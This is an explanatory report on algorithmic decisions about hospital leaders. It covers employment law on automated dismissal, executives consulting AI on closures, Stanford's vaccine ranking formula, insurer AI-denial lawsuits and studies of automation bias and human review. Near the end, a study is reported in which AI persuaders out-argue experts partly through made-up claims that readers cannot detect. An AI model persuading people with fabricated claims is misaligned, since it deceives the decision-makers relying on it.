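Being able to sue a supplier could matter a great deal to a medical leader, because a hospital with eight senior leaders has far too few to show adverse impact statistically, while a supplier that scores leaders at 200 hospitals may have enough data. The agent theory could also apply to a college if hospitals hand over their screening to it. It fits less well if the college certifies doctors for its own purposes and hospitals merely take the certificate into account.

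### California, Illinois and Colorado

California has gone furthest in restricting automated dismissal. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output misleading, the employer may not use the output.

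When the employer announces the decision, it must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of her own data, but the law does not require the employer to explain how the model weighed them.

Corroboration may be a weak safeguard. The reviewer is allowed to use the same data as the model, so he or she could "corroborate" the flag by rereading the same survey comments and agreeing with it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also notes that the act does not define "primarily". But once she shows that the hospital used such a system, the hospital must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

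The penalty is only $500 per violation, and the act gives employees no right to sue, although they may try to under another California statute. The act covers county hospitals and public hospital districts, but covers the University of California, which runs several large medical centres, only if the university's regents agree.

In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have covered hiring, evaluations and promotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. California's existing discrimination rules already apply to automated systems in those decisions. The state's privacy rules add rights to notice and information from January 2027, but they generally apply only to for-profit businesses, so they don't cover most hospitals.

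Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers must also tell staff that they use AI for these purposes. The law does not require human review or an explanation of a particular decision.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Employers must give notice before using a covered system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role in plain language. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), they must also, on request and where commercially reasonable, offer review by a trained person who can override the decision and does not simply defer to the system. People can correct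 wrong facts about themselves, but not scores or predictions. The medical director could therefore correct a complaint recorded under the wrong name but could not demand a better leadership score.

She may not have any of these rights if she works in a hospital. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, are exempt with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). HIPAA covers nearly all hospitals, so a Colorado hospital should find out whether decisions about its own staff are among the exceptions.

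Enforcement is uncertain too. Colorado adopted its detailed rules in November 2026, but the AI company xAI is challenging the act. Under a court order, the state's attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that this promise is not binding.

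### What the medical director can demand

Suppose she is an employee and the chief executive did little more than follow the flag.

| Place | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | That software made the decision | How it used her data | On request | Contest it with the hospital, then go to the regulator or a court |
| United Kingdom | That software made the decision | How it used her data | On request | Contest it with the hospital, then the ICO, a court or, if dismissed, a tribunal |
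| California, from July 2027 | With the decision | A description of her own data, on request | Before the hospital uses the output | None in the act, but she can complain to the Labor Commissioner |
| Illinois | That the hospital uses AI | None | None | A discrimination complaint to the state |
| Colorado, from January 2027, if her hospital is covered | Before use | Within 30 days | On request, if commercially reasonable | Reconsideration as part of the review |

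If the chief executive investigated properly and made up his own mind, she loses most of the special rights in the first three rows. She can still ask for her personal data in Europe and the UK, and employment and discrimination law still apply. Hospitals therefore have a reason to play down the software's role. She should ask for records of when the flag arrived, what else the chief executive read, and what happened to other leaders the model flagged. If the model flagged five leaders in three years and all five lost their posts, it is hard to believe that he used the flags only as background information.

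Removing a medical director from her role may not count as a dismissal. Many medical directors are also practising doctors, and the hospital may end her management role but keep her as a consultant. In the UK she might then have no unfair dismissal claim, though she could still argue that the hospital broke her contract. In California she would have to show that losing the role was a "disciplinary" decision, a term that SB 947 does not define.

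### Contractors, board members and voluntary certificates

Data protection law in the EU and UK protects individuals whether or not they are employees, so a contractor or an unpaid board member can use the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act's employment category extends to "work-related relationships" and access to self-employment. This should cover a contracted medical director, but it is less clear whether it covers a non-executive who attends ten meetings a year.

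In the UK, only employees can claim unfair dismissal, while the Equality Act 2010 also protects many contractors and office-holders from discrimination. The fit and proper person test applies to non-executive directors as well as executives.

California bars many hospitals from employing doctors to treat patients, so a medical director may work for a medical group that has a contract with the hospital. SB 947 protects only employees, but it defines an employer to include anyone who controls a person's working conditions indirectly or through someone else. The director could therefore argue that the hospital is her employer, though no court has yet had reason to decide this.

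Control also matters in American federal law. In a 2003 case about doctors who owned and ran a clinic in Oregon, the Supreme Court held that whether such people count as employees depends largely on how much control the organisation has over them. A medical director who answers to a chief executive probably counts as an employee, while a board member who helps oversee that chief executive may not. Contractors can sue over race discrimination under a separate statute, Section 1981, but it does not cover age or sex.

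The law protects people least consistently when a certificate is voluntary. Protection under Article 22 of the GDPR depends largely on whether failing has a significant effect, and failing a certificate that hospitals ignore may have none. The UK's Equality Act is broader, because it covers qualifications that help someone work in a profession as well as compulsory ones. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires bodies that offer professional certification exams to make those exams accessible, but SB 947 would not help a doctor who failed a college's test, because the college is not her employer. Her best route may be the college's appeal procedure, which a doctor should read before paying for the test.

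## Taking algorithmic advice on a critical decision

The medical director whose hospital scores her can also ask software for advice on her decisions about other people. The highest-stakes decisions include closing a unit, rationing care when patients outnumber beds, merging hospitals, suspending a service and removing a senior clinician, and all of them are hard to reverse. When a maternity unit closes, for example, its midwives soon find other jobs, and many will stay in them even if the board changes its mind.

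### What leaders ask software for

Software can forecast next year's births, compare the costs and effects of several options, summarise hundreds of pages of consultation responses, or generate arguments against the board's preferred plan. The board can later check a forecast against the actual number of births, but it may never find out that a summary omitted a midwife's warning.

In *Disciplined, not dazzled*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, four leaders of American health systems described how they use AI. Sutter Health in California asks it how to respond to cuts in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and uses the answers to challenge its own thinking. Allina Health in Minneapolis uses it to test assumptions about its market. Henry Ford Health in Detroit uses it to draft strategic plans and presentations, which a person must sign off.

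Steven Travers, chief information officer at Broward Health in Florida, gave one AI agent the organisation's strategy documents and told it to write a market strategy for the next two years. A second agent judged whether the draft was good enough for the executives. If it wasn't, a third suggested improvements and the first rewrote it. The executives were impressed, partly because the result contained many ideas they had already discussed. But the software was working from their own documents, so the overlap gave them little new reason to believe those ideas.

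At Henry Ford, executives used to pass drafts around for a couple of weeks, and chief executive Bob Riney said that review is now minimal by comparison. The shorter review is a clear gain for a slide deck, but with a closure it may remove the chance for someone to raise a problem, such as the head of ambulances pointing out that the road floods every winter.

None of the four described asking AI whether to close a unit or remove a surgeon, and Allina's chief executive said it avoids relying on AI alone for complex ethical dilemmas. Four interviews also can't show how common any of this is. *AI deserves a seat at the table* (Kraemer, 2025) reports a show of hands among several hundred directors from every industry, in which about half used AI but only 10% used it in any depth for board work. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* likewise found that most directors considered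 it peripheral.

Kraemer, who used to run the health-care company Baxter, makes a good case for using AI more. Directors mostly know what they hear from managers, who may prefer to talk about what is going well. Before a meeting about closing a unit, a hospital director could use AI to find out what happened when other hospitals closed similar ones. According to Loh and Eleftheriou, medical leaders at RACMA's 2025 conference hoped AI would draw attention to health inequities but feared it could misdirect priorities.

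In a surge, leaders may have to use whatever tool is available. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, Michigan Medicine prepared a field hospital at an indoor running track for stable patients, and had to decide whom to send there. Two weeks before the planned opening, it chose a model from the software company Epic that scored each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100. Epic had not developed the model for covid patients, and no peer-reviewed research showed how well it worked, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. Two weeks is too short for a full trial, but a hospital in that position can calculate scores for patients it has already treated and count how many of those with low scores later needed intensive care.

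### Experiments on advice to managers

There seems to be no published experiment in which medical leaders took AI advice on a closure or on rationing. The nearest evidence comes from managers in general, who forecast a share price. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a chart of the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then forecast again.

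Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved.

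The researchers assigned people at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of advice moved opinion in opposite directions. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because everyone forecast the price of the same stock, Nvidia, and the optimists might have done better if it had jumped. Nobody in the experiment consulted ChatGPT and then discussed its answer with colleagues, although the researchers suggest that leaders do this.

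Later work gives a likely reason for the optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. Returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the models extrapolated too much from past trends. Their forecasts were too optimistic and their forecast ranges too narrow. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that the models show these biases even though they can describe the relevant theory, and that rewording the request reduces the extrapolation only modestly.

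People have the same biases as models, so a manager's unaided forecast is not necessarily better. But a hospital that wants to close beds because admissions have fallen for three years should not rely on a model to account for the possibility that the fall may stop. It should check what happened in other places after a similar fall, and be suspicious of a narrow forecast range.

In a 2024 University of Cambridge experiment with simulated companies, AI outperformed human executives on most measures, according to Business Insider. It coped worse with unexpected shocks, such as a pandemic, and a virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the humans. This suggests that AI advice may be less reliable during a surge, though a simulated company is very different from a hospital.

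INSEAD and the Wharton School had human boards and a board of AI agents discuss the same business case, then compared them. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, their account of the experiment, presents language models as a source of better-informed advice than overextended, part-time directors can often give. The Institute of Directors' columnist joked in *Aye, robot* that human directors might soon become an endangered species. A single case can show which board prepared and argued more thoroughly, but not whose decision would have worked. A human board can still benefit from AI's advantage in getting through the papers by using software to prepare and then holding its own discussion.

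Newer models have replaced those available to the Cambridge researchers in 2024, and the ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data. Even the December 2025 study by Chen and colleagues predates the models on sale in late 2026. Current models may give better advice, but a hospital needs evidence that they do so for decisions like its own.

### How Stanford ranked its staff for a vaccine

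In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California hurriedly followed a fixed formula, not AI, to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of covid-19 vaccine. It had announced that it would give priority to staff who cared directly for patients, those most exposed to the virus, and those most at risk of complications, according to Local News Matters. It also had expert guidance, as its planning committee included a member of the federal government's vaccine advisory committee, according to Stanford Health Care's *With guidance from faculty experts, Stanford Medicine prepares to deploy COVID-19 vaccine*.

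The list for those doses included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reports that many residents and fellows regularly treated covid patients. The list did include senior doctors who had worked from home since March. One resident told the Los Angeles Times that some specialists in critical care and infectious disease were also left out.

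The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, and those with the highest scores came first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Employees got points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, and for matching state health guidelines. They also got points for their jobs, based on how common covid was in their role and department, what percentage of tests there were positive, and what share of Stanford's tests came from their role, as Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* explains. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) pointed out that the first two job measures look oddly similar. Exposure to covid patients was not a factor, according to *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19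 vaccinations?* (2021).

Residents lost points on location and age. They had no assigned "location" because they move between units, and they got zero points for it, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Most would also have been too old for the points given to the youngest staff and much too young for those given to the oldest. A blank location seems to have counted as an absence of risk, when it should have prompted someone to ask where these doctors worked.

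Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, also explained that the formula put most residents among the first 10,000 staff. She said leaders did not realise that the points for age would keep nearly all of them out of the first 5,000, the point at which supplies ran out.

Stanford also had to make a value judgment about whether to use scarce vaccine to prevent as many deaths or as many infections as possible. In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, Ross and Brodwin (2020) concluded that its formula seemed to aim at preventing deaths. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, defended the variables as similar to those at other hospitals. He said that giving more weight to severe illness could move younger staff down the list, while giving more weight to caring for covid patients would move others down.

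Either aim is defensible, but adding up points for age and exposure serves neither well. A 68-year-old executive who works from home has almost no chance of catching covid at work. Her risk of dying from an infection caught there is that chance multiplied by the chance that the infection would kill her, so it is close to zero however dangerous covid would be for her. A formula that adds points still gives her full points for her age.

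### Who had checked the list, and how leaders explained it

Sources disagree about how the results were checked. The chief residents wrote that leaders found the error on Tuesday 15 December and decided not to change the plan before its release on Thursday. A neurology resident told NPR by email that people had reviewed the results several times. Sehgal would not tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known about an error in the formula. He said that the lists were meant for review, that staff took them as final once they were published, and that leaders began correcting them on Thursday morning.

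Staff received an email on Friday saying that the algorithm had left out trainees "despite the best efforts of many leaders to advocate for the trainees", according to The Hill's *Stanford doctors hold protest over university's vaccine rollout plan*. This suggests that some leaders had seen the problem and objected, but that the list went out anyway. Stanford's top executives also conceded that they should have acted faster.

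A simple test would have revealed the fault. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff for their job, age and level of training and checked who ranked highest. Residents could also have pointed out the fault, but none helped design the scheme and they had no way to comment on it once it was running, according to the journalist Karen Hao in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021). Residents quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* said leaders had earlier indicated that residents would be in the first wave of vaccinations.

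When residents protested on Friday 18 December, a director told them that "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked. In its official statement, Stanford took "complete responsibility" for the errors. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in health algorithms, objected to blaming a formula that the leaders had designed themselves. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor, considered it an honest mistake by people who wanted to use data to guide their decisions. Both views can be right, because well-meaning leaders still have to check what their formula does.

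Stanford corrected the mistake quickly but not neatly. The head of surgery asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident to be vaccinated in their place, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). On Friday evening the hospital gave out doses first come, first served, and one resident queued for 90 minutes. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine. Departments now decided who went first, using three exposure levels that ranged from intensive care and covid wards down to remote work.

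Other hospitals nearby had avoided the problem with simpler methods. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco brought together doctors, administrators and ethicists, who put everyone working in the covid units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into the same priority group. A lottery then allocated early appointments. Kaiser Permanente, which made similar plans for 21 medical centres, never considered an algorithm. Staff can understand a rule such as "emergency rooms first" and object to it before vaccinations begin. Committees can still be unfair, though, and a list from a department head may favour people he likes.

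### Six steps before acting on advice

These steps draw on the experiments and on Stanford's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on medical leaders.

1. Write down the question and the values at stake before anyone opens the software. "Whom should we vaccinate first?" is too vague, because preventing deaths and preventing infections lead to different lists.
2. Ask each leader to record a view privately, with a number and a range where possible. The first forecasts in the Nvidia experiment let the researchers measure how far the advice moved people, and a board can do the same. If eight directors change their minds after reading one output, the board has one new piece of evidence, not eight.
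3. Ask for several options, including making no change and getting most of the benefit with less harm. Two hospitals that are thinking of merging could share a single department first.
4. Vary the assumptions until the recommendation changes. If the output is a ranking, print the names above the real cut-off and look for who is missing.
5. Seek dissent from people who know the work and people who will bear the consequences, and let them speak before the chief executive does. Software can also produce a case against the plan, but a second agent may share the first one's errors.
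6. Decide, and record the reasons. The record should cover which advice the board accepted or rejected, which data and version of the software produced it, what would change the board's mind, and when it will look again.

In a surge, leaders may have only an hour for all this. They can still write down their own estimates, try the rule on yesterday's patients and ask a ward nurse what is wrong with the result. They should settle the values before the surge.

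The same steps apply to a decision about removing a surgeon. Suppose software reports that he had 8 deaths last year when his patients' risks implied 4. Besides removing him, the hospital could supervise him or limit his operations while someone investigates. It should test the expected figure of 4, which may be too low if colleagues send him their hardest cases. The excess could also be due to chance, since among 40 equally good surgeons with 4 expected deaths each, about two would have 8 or more. The hospital should still investigate the deaths, and limit his work in the meantime if patients may be in danger.

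### An invented example: closing a maternity unit

Suppose a board runs a maternity unit with 2,000 births a year, 40 minutes from a larger unit in a city. The figures here are invented. An advisory system estimates that closing the smaller unit would prevent 4 serious harms to mothers or babies each year, because the city unit always has senior doctors present, but that longer journeys would add 3. The system recommends closure because it would prevent an estimated one serious harm a year overall.

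The advice reverses if longer journeys would cause more than 4 harms, a third above the estimate of 3, or if closing would prevent fewer than 3 harms, a quarter below the estimate of 4. If both estimates are too favourable to closure, an error of about 14% in each is enough to reverse the advice (4 × 0.86 and 3 × 1.14 are both about 3.4).

The board should therefore ask how the system arrived at its travel estimate of 3. It may have used average daytime driving times. Suppose the ambulance service reports that journeys take longer, and the board raises the estimate by half, to 4.5. Closing the unit would then cause one more serious harm every two years than it prevented.

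The board should also ask how uncertain the estimates are. Suppose each has a standard error of 30%, which is 1.2 harms for the benefit and 0.9 for travel. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the net benefit of 1 has a standard error of 1.5 (√(1.2² + 0.9²)), and the chance that closing does more harm than good is about 25%. A board might reasonably accept those odds, but it should not tell the public that closing the unit will make births safer.

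So far the system has only assessed whether to close the unit. Suppose the board asks for alternatives and gets two. The board could close the unit but offer remote families free rooms near the city hospital in the last weeks of pregnancy, which would halve the harm from travel. Or it could keep the unit open and recruit more senior doctors, which would prevent 2 of the 4 harms.

| Option | Harms prevented | Harms added by travel | Overall benefit | Overall benefit if travel harms are 50% higher |
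|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Close and offer rooms | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Stay open and recruit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Simply closing the unit is the worst of the three options on either assumption, but the system recommended it when the only alternative was to change nothing. The choice between the other two depends on the travel estimate, whether the rooms would be used, and whether senior doctors would come to a small town. The board can investigate the last two before it decides.

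### What the maternity model leaves out

The total does not show who gains and who loses. Suppose a fifth of the births are to families in remote valleys, who bear all the extra harm from travel and get a fifth of the benefit. Closing the unit then prevents 0.8 harms a year among their 400 births and adds 3, leaving them with 2.2 more, while the other 1,600 births have 3.2 fewer. There is still one fewer harm a year overall, but the board now has to decide whether it may make childbirth more dangerous for one group to make it safer for a larger one, and a more accurate forecast would not settle that question.

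Counting "serious harms" also gives a stillbirth the same weight as a haemorrhage from which the mother recovers. If most of the 4 harms prevented are haemorrhages and most of the 3 added are stillbirths, few parents would consider closing the unit an improvement.

Other consequences do not appear in the maternity figures. Anaesthetists who cover the unit may leave when it closes, and the hospital may then struggle to provide emergency surgery at night. The city unit may not have room for 2,000 more births. A forecast of staff shortages can also come true partly because the board commissioned it, since a rumour of closure can drive midwives away and make the unit unsafe.

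The board may never find out from its own results whether its decision was right. Suppose the area would average 10 serious harms a year with the unit open and 9 with it closed. Because such small counts vary widely by chance, the board would need about 150 years of data before the closure and another 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Within a year of closing the maternity unit, the board can find out whether the reasoning behind the closure was sound. It can measure how long the journeys take, how many babies are born on the way, how often the city unit turns women away, and whether senior doctors are actually present there at night. Before closing the unit, the board should write down which results would make it reconsider, and it should keep the building and some of the staff until it has those results.

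## Making human review effective

Suppose a hospital's advisory system recommends suspending heart surgery, and the chief executive signs the box marked "reviewed by". His signature shows only that he received the form. He may not have read the recommendation, or may have had no way to spot a mistake in it, but anyone who opens the file later will see it recorded as reviewed by a person.

The value of a reviewer's sign-off depends largely on how managers organise the reviewer's work. In two American lawsuits, plaintiffs accuse health insurers of letting software replace the judgement of the people meant to decide.

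### Cigna's batches and naviHealth's targets

Cigna faces a lawsuit over PxDx, a claims-processing system. The complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Cigna has publicly defended PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

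If the allegation is true, the doctors had the authority to approve each claim and the training to judge it, but nobody can read a patient's records in a second. Their managers could have seen from the time stamps how quickly the doctors decided each claim. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

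The other case concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It forecasts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. According to the newsletter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a 20-day forecast, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, a case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have had to take about a week from others. A target like this turns the forecast into a rule, even if the software doesn't change. But patients with the same forecast can need very different amounts of care, which is why a person should review each case.

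The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose cover for rehabilitation ended after about 19 days. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they paid premiums for a promised review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth has said the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

The complaint alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. Many posts about the case describe the 90% figure as nH Predict's "error rate", but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. According to the newsletter, federal investigators found that 97% of appealed denials were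 reversed among requests naviHealth had processed. This is a finding rather than an allegation, but it also covers only appealed denials.

A judge let part of the Lokken case go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reports that the court ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about the tool. The order is not a finding of wrongdoing. UnitedHealth filed a revised defence on 4 September 2026. By August, the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify a class, and the case had not reached trial.

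### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a research seminar in Germany. They define oversight as deliberate work that an organisation must assign to particular people and train them to do. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

The framework requires reviewers to be able to notice a problem and act on it. A reviewer assessing the recommendation to suspend heart surgery needs the authority to block that recommendation. A deputy who reports to the executive who bought the system may be unable to use that authority in practice. The reviewer must also be able to judge this kind of output, and a finance director who can check the projected savings may not be able to check an adjusted death rate. The time needed depends on the task. An hour may be enough for a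 list of names, but not for a merger model with sixty assumptions.

A reviewer who sees only the system's report can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. For that she needs independent evidence, such as the operating notes for the deaths the system counted or a conversation with the theatre nurses.

An experiment on software reviewers shows how much the information available to a reviewer can matter. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of clinical AI agents and asked language models to find them. Models that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct cases. Together with a rule-based checker that used the full patient record, the models caught 97% of the planted errors.

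Reviewers must also be able to disagree without being punished for it. If naviHealth's staff faced discipline for departing from the forecast, more training or time would have made little difference. A hospital can create the same pressure to agree by accident, for example by asking for written reasons only when a reviewer rejects the advice, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. One person reviews each output as it arrives, another looks for patterns across many outputs and can have the system changed, and a third checks that the organisation is following the rules. The Veterans Health Administration lacked the second layer when it made nobody responsible for acting on two critical evaluations of its star ratings.

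### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. No trials seem to have tested it in medical leaders reviewing algorithmic advice about their organisations, but several studies have tested doctors on clinical cases.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, while for the other group the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because everyone had taken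 it.

A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each case based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but the interval is wide, so it could be small.

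Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. A board that has received three good forecasts from a system may similarly be too ready to trust the fourth.

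References can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

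The danger arose when the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors then kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, a board should have someone open the sources behind a recommendation and look for evidence against it, because a real source can still be misleading.

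Human review worked well in other studies. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, but cardiologists usually spotted them and made fewer errors overall with the model's help. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition.

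A doctor who checks a note can compare it with her own memory of the consultation, but according to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot. A director who has read only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

### When the system argues its case

A reviewer may also face software that is very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Volunteers in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

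The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In another experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

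The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and contained many more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and volunteers could barely tell when their partner had made things up.

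The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy, not managers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An advisory system may have no such instruction, but an executive who wants a merger can easily ask it for the strongest possible case. The effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points about ten months later, but this helps little if the board has already closed the unit by then.

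Boards can limit how much material they have to review by asking for a single page that lists every factual claim separately, and they can have someone check a random sample of the claims before the meeting. If one director has spent an evening discussing the closure with the system, the others should know, because she has heard dozens of arguments that they haven't.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

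Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases. Its reviewers correct 60% of the errors but also overturn 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 100 cases, 4 of the 10 errors remain, and the reviewers add 4.5 new ones by overturning correct outputs (5% of 90). Review therefore lowers the error rate only slightly, from 10% to 8.5%.

If reviewers overturn 10% of correct outputs, they introduce 9 errors instead of 4.5. The final error rate is then 4% + 9% = 13%, which is worse than with no review.

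In general, if the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, and they overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the system is wrong in 10% of cases (*e*) and reviewers catch 60% of its errors (*c*), review stops helping once they overturn more than about 6.7% of correct outputs (*f*). This limit becomes much stricter as the system improves. If the system is wrong in only 2% of cases, reviewers who still catch 60% of errors but overturn 5% of correct outputs would raise the error rate from 2% to 5.7%.

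The counts published by Chanda and colleagues allow the same calculation with real doctors. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases (12.5%). The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases (34%), but wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right (10%). Their final error rate was 17.4%, so they would have made fewer errors by copying CORA every time. However, these were exam questions with everything a doctor needed on the screen, whereas a hospital's staff know things about a surgeon or a road that no system has recorded.

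The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are for a board. Suppose wrongly closing a unit does ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping one open, since the board can still close the open unit next year. For 100 recommendations to close, the system's 10 errors would do 100 points of harm without review. With the less careful reviewers, 4 wrong closures and 9 wrong refusals to close would do 49. Review would then be worth having even though it raises the number of errors from 10 to 13.

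### Planted errors and rehearsed decisions

A hospital can't work out these rates from ordinary use, because it often doesn't know which outputs were wrong. It can measure them by giving reviewers a mix of outputs it knows are wrong and outputs it has verified. Reviewers should know that the hospital does this, but not which cases it has planted. Someone must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

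A hospital can estimate reviewers' catch rate from the share of planted errors they reject, and their false-overturn rate from the share of verified outputs they reject. It needs both rates because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

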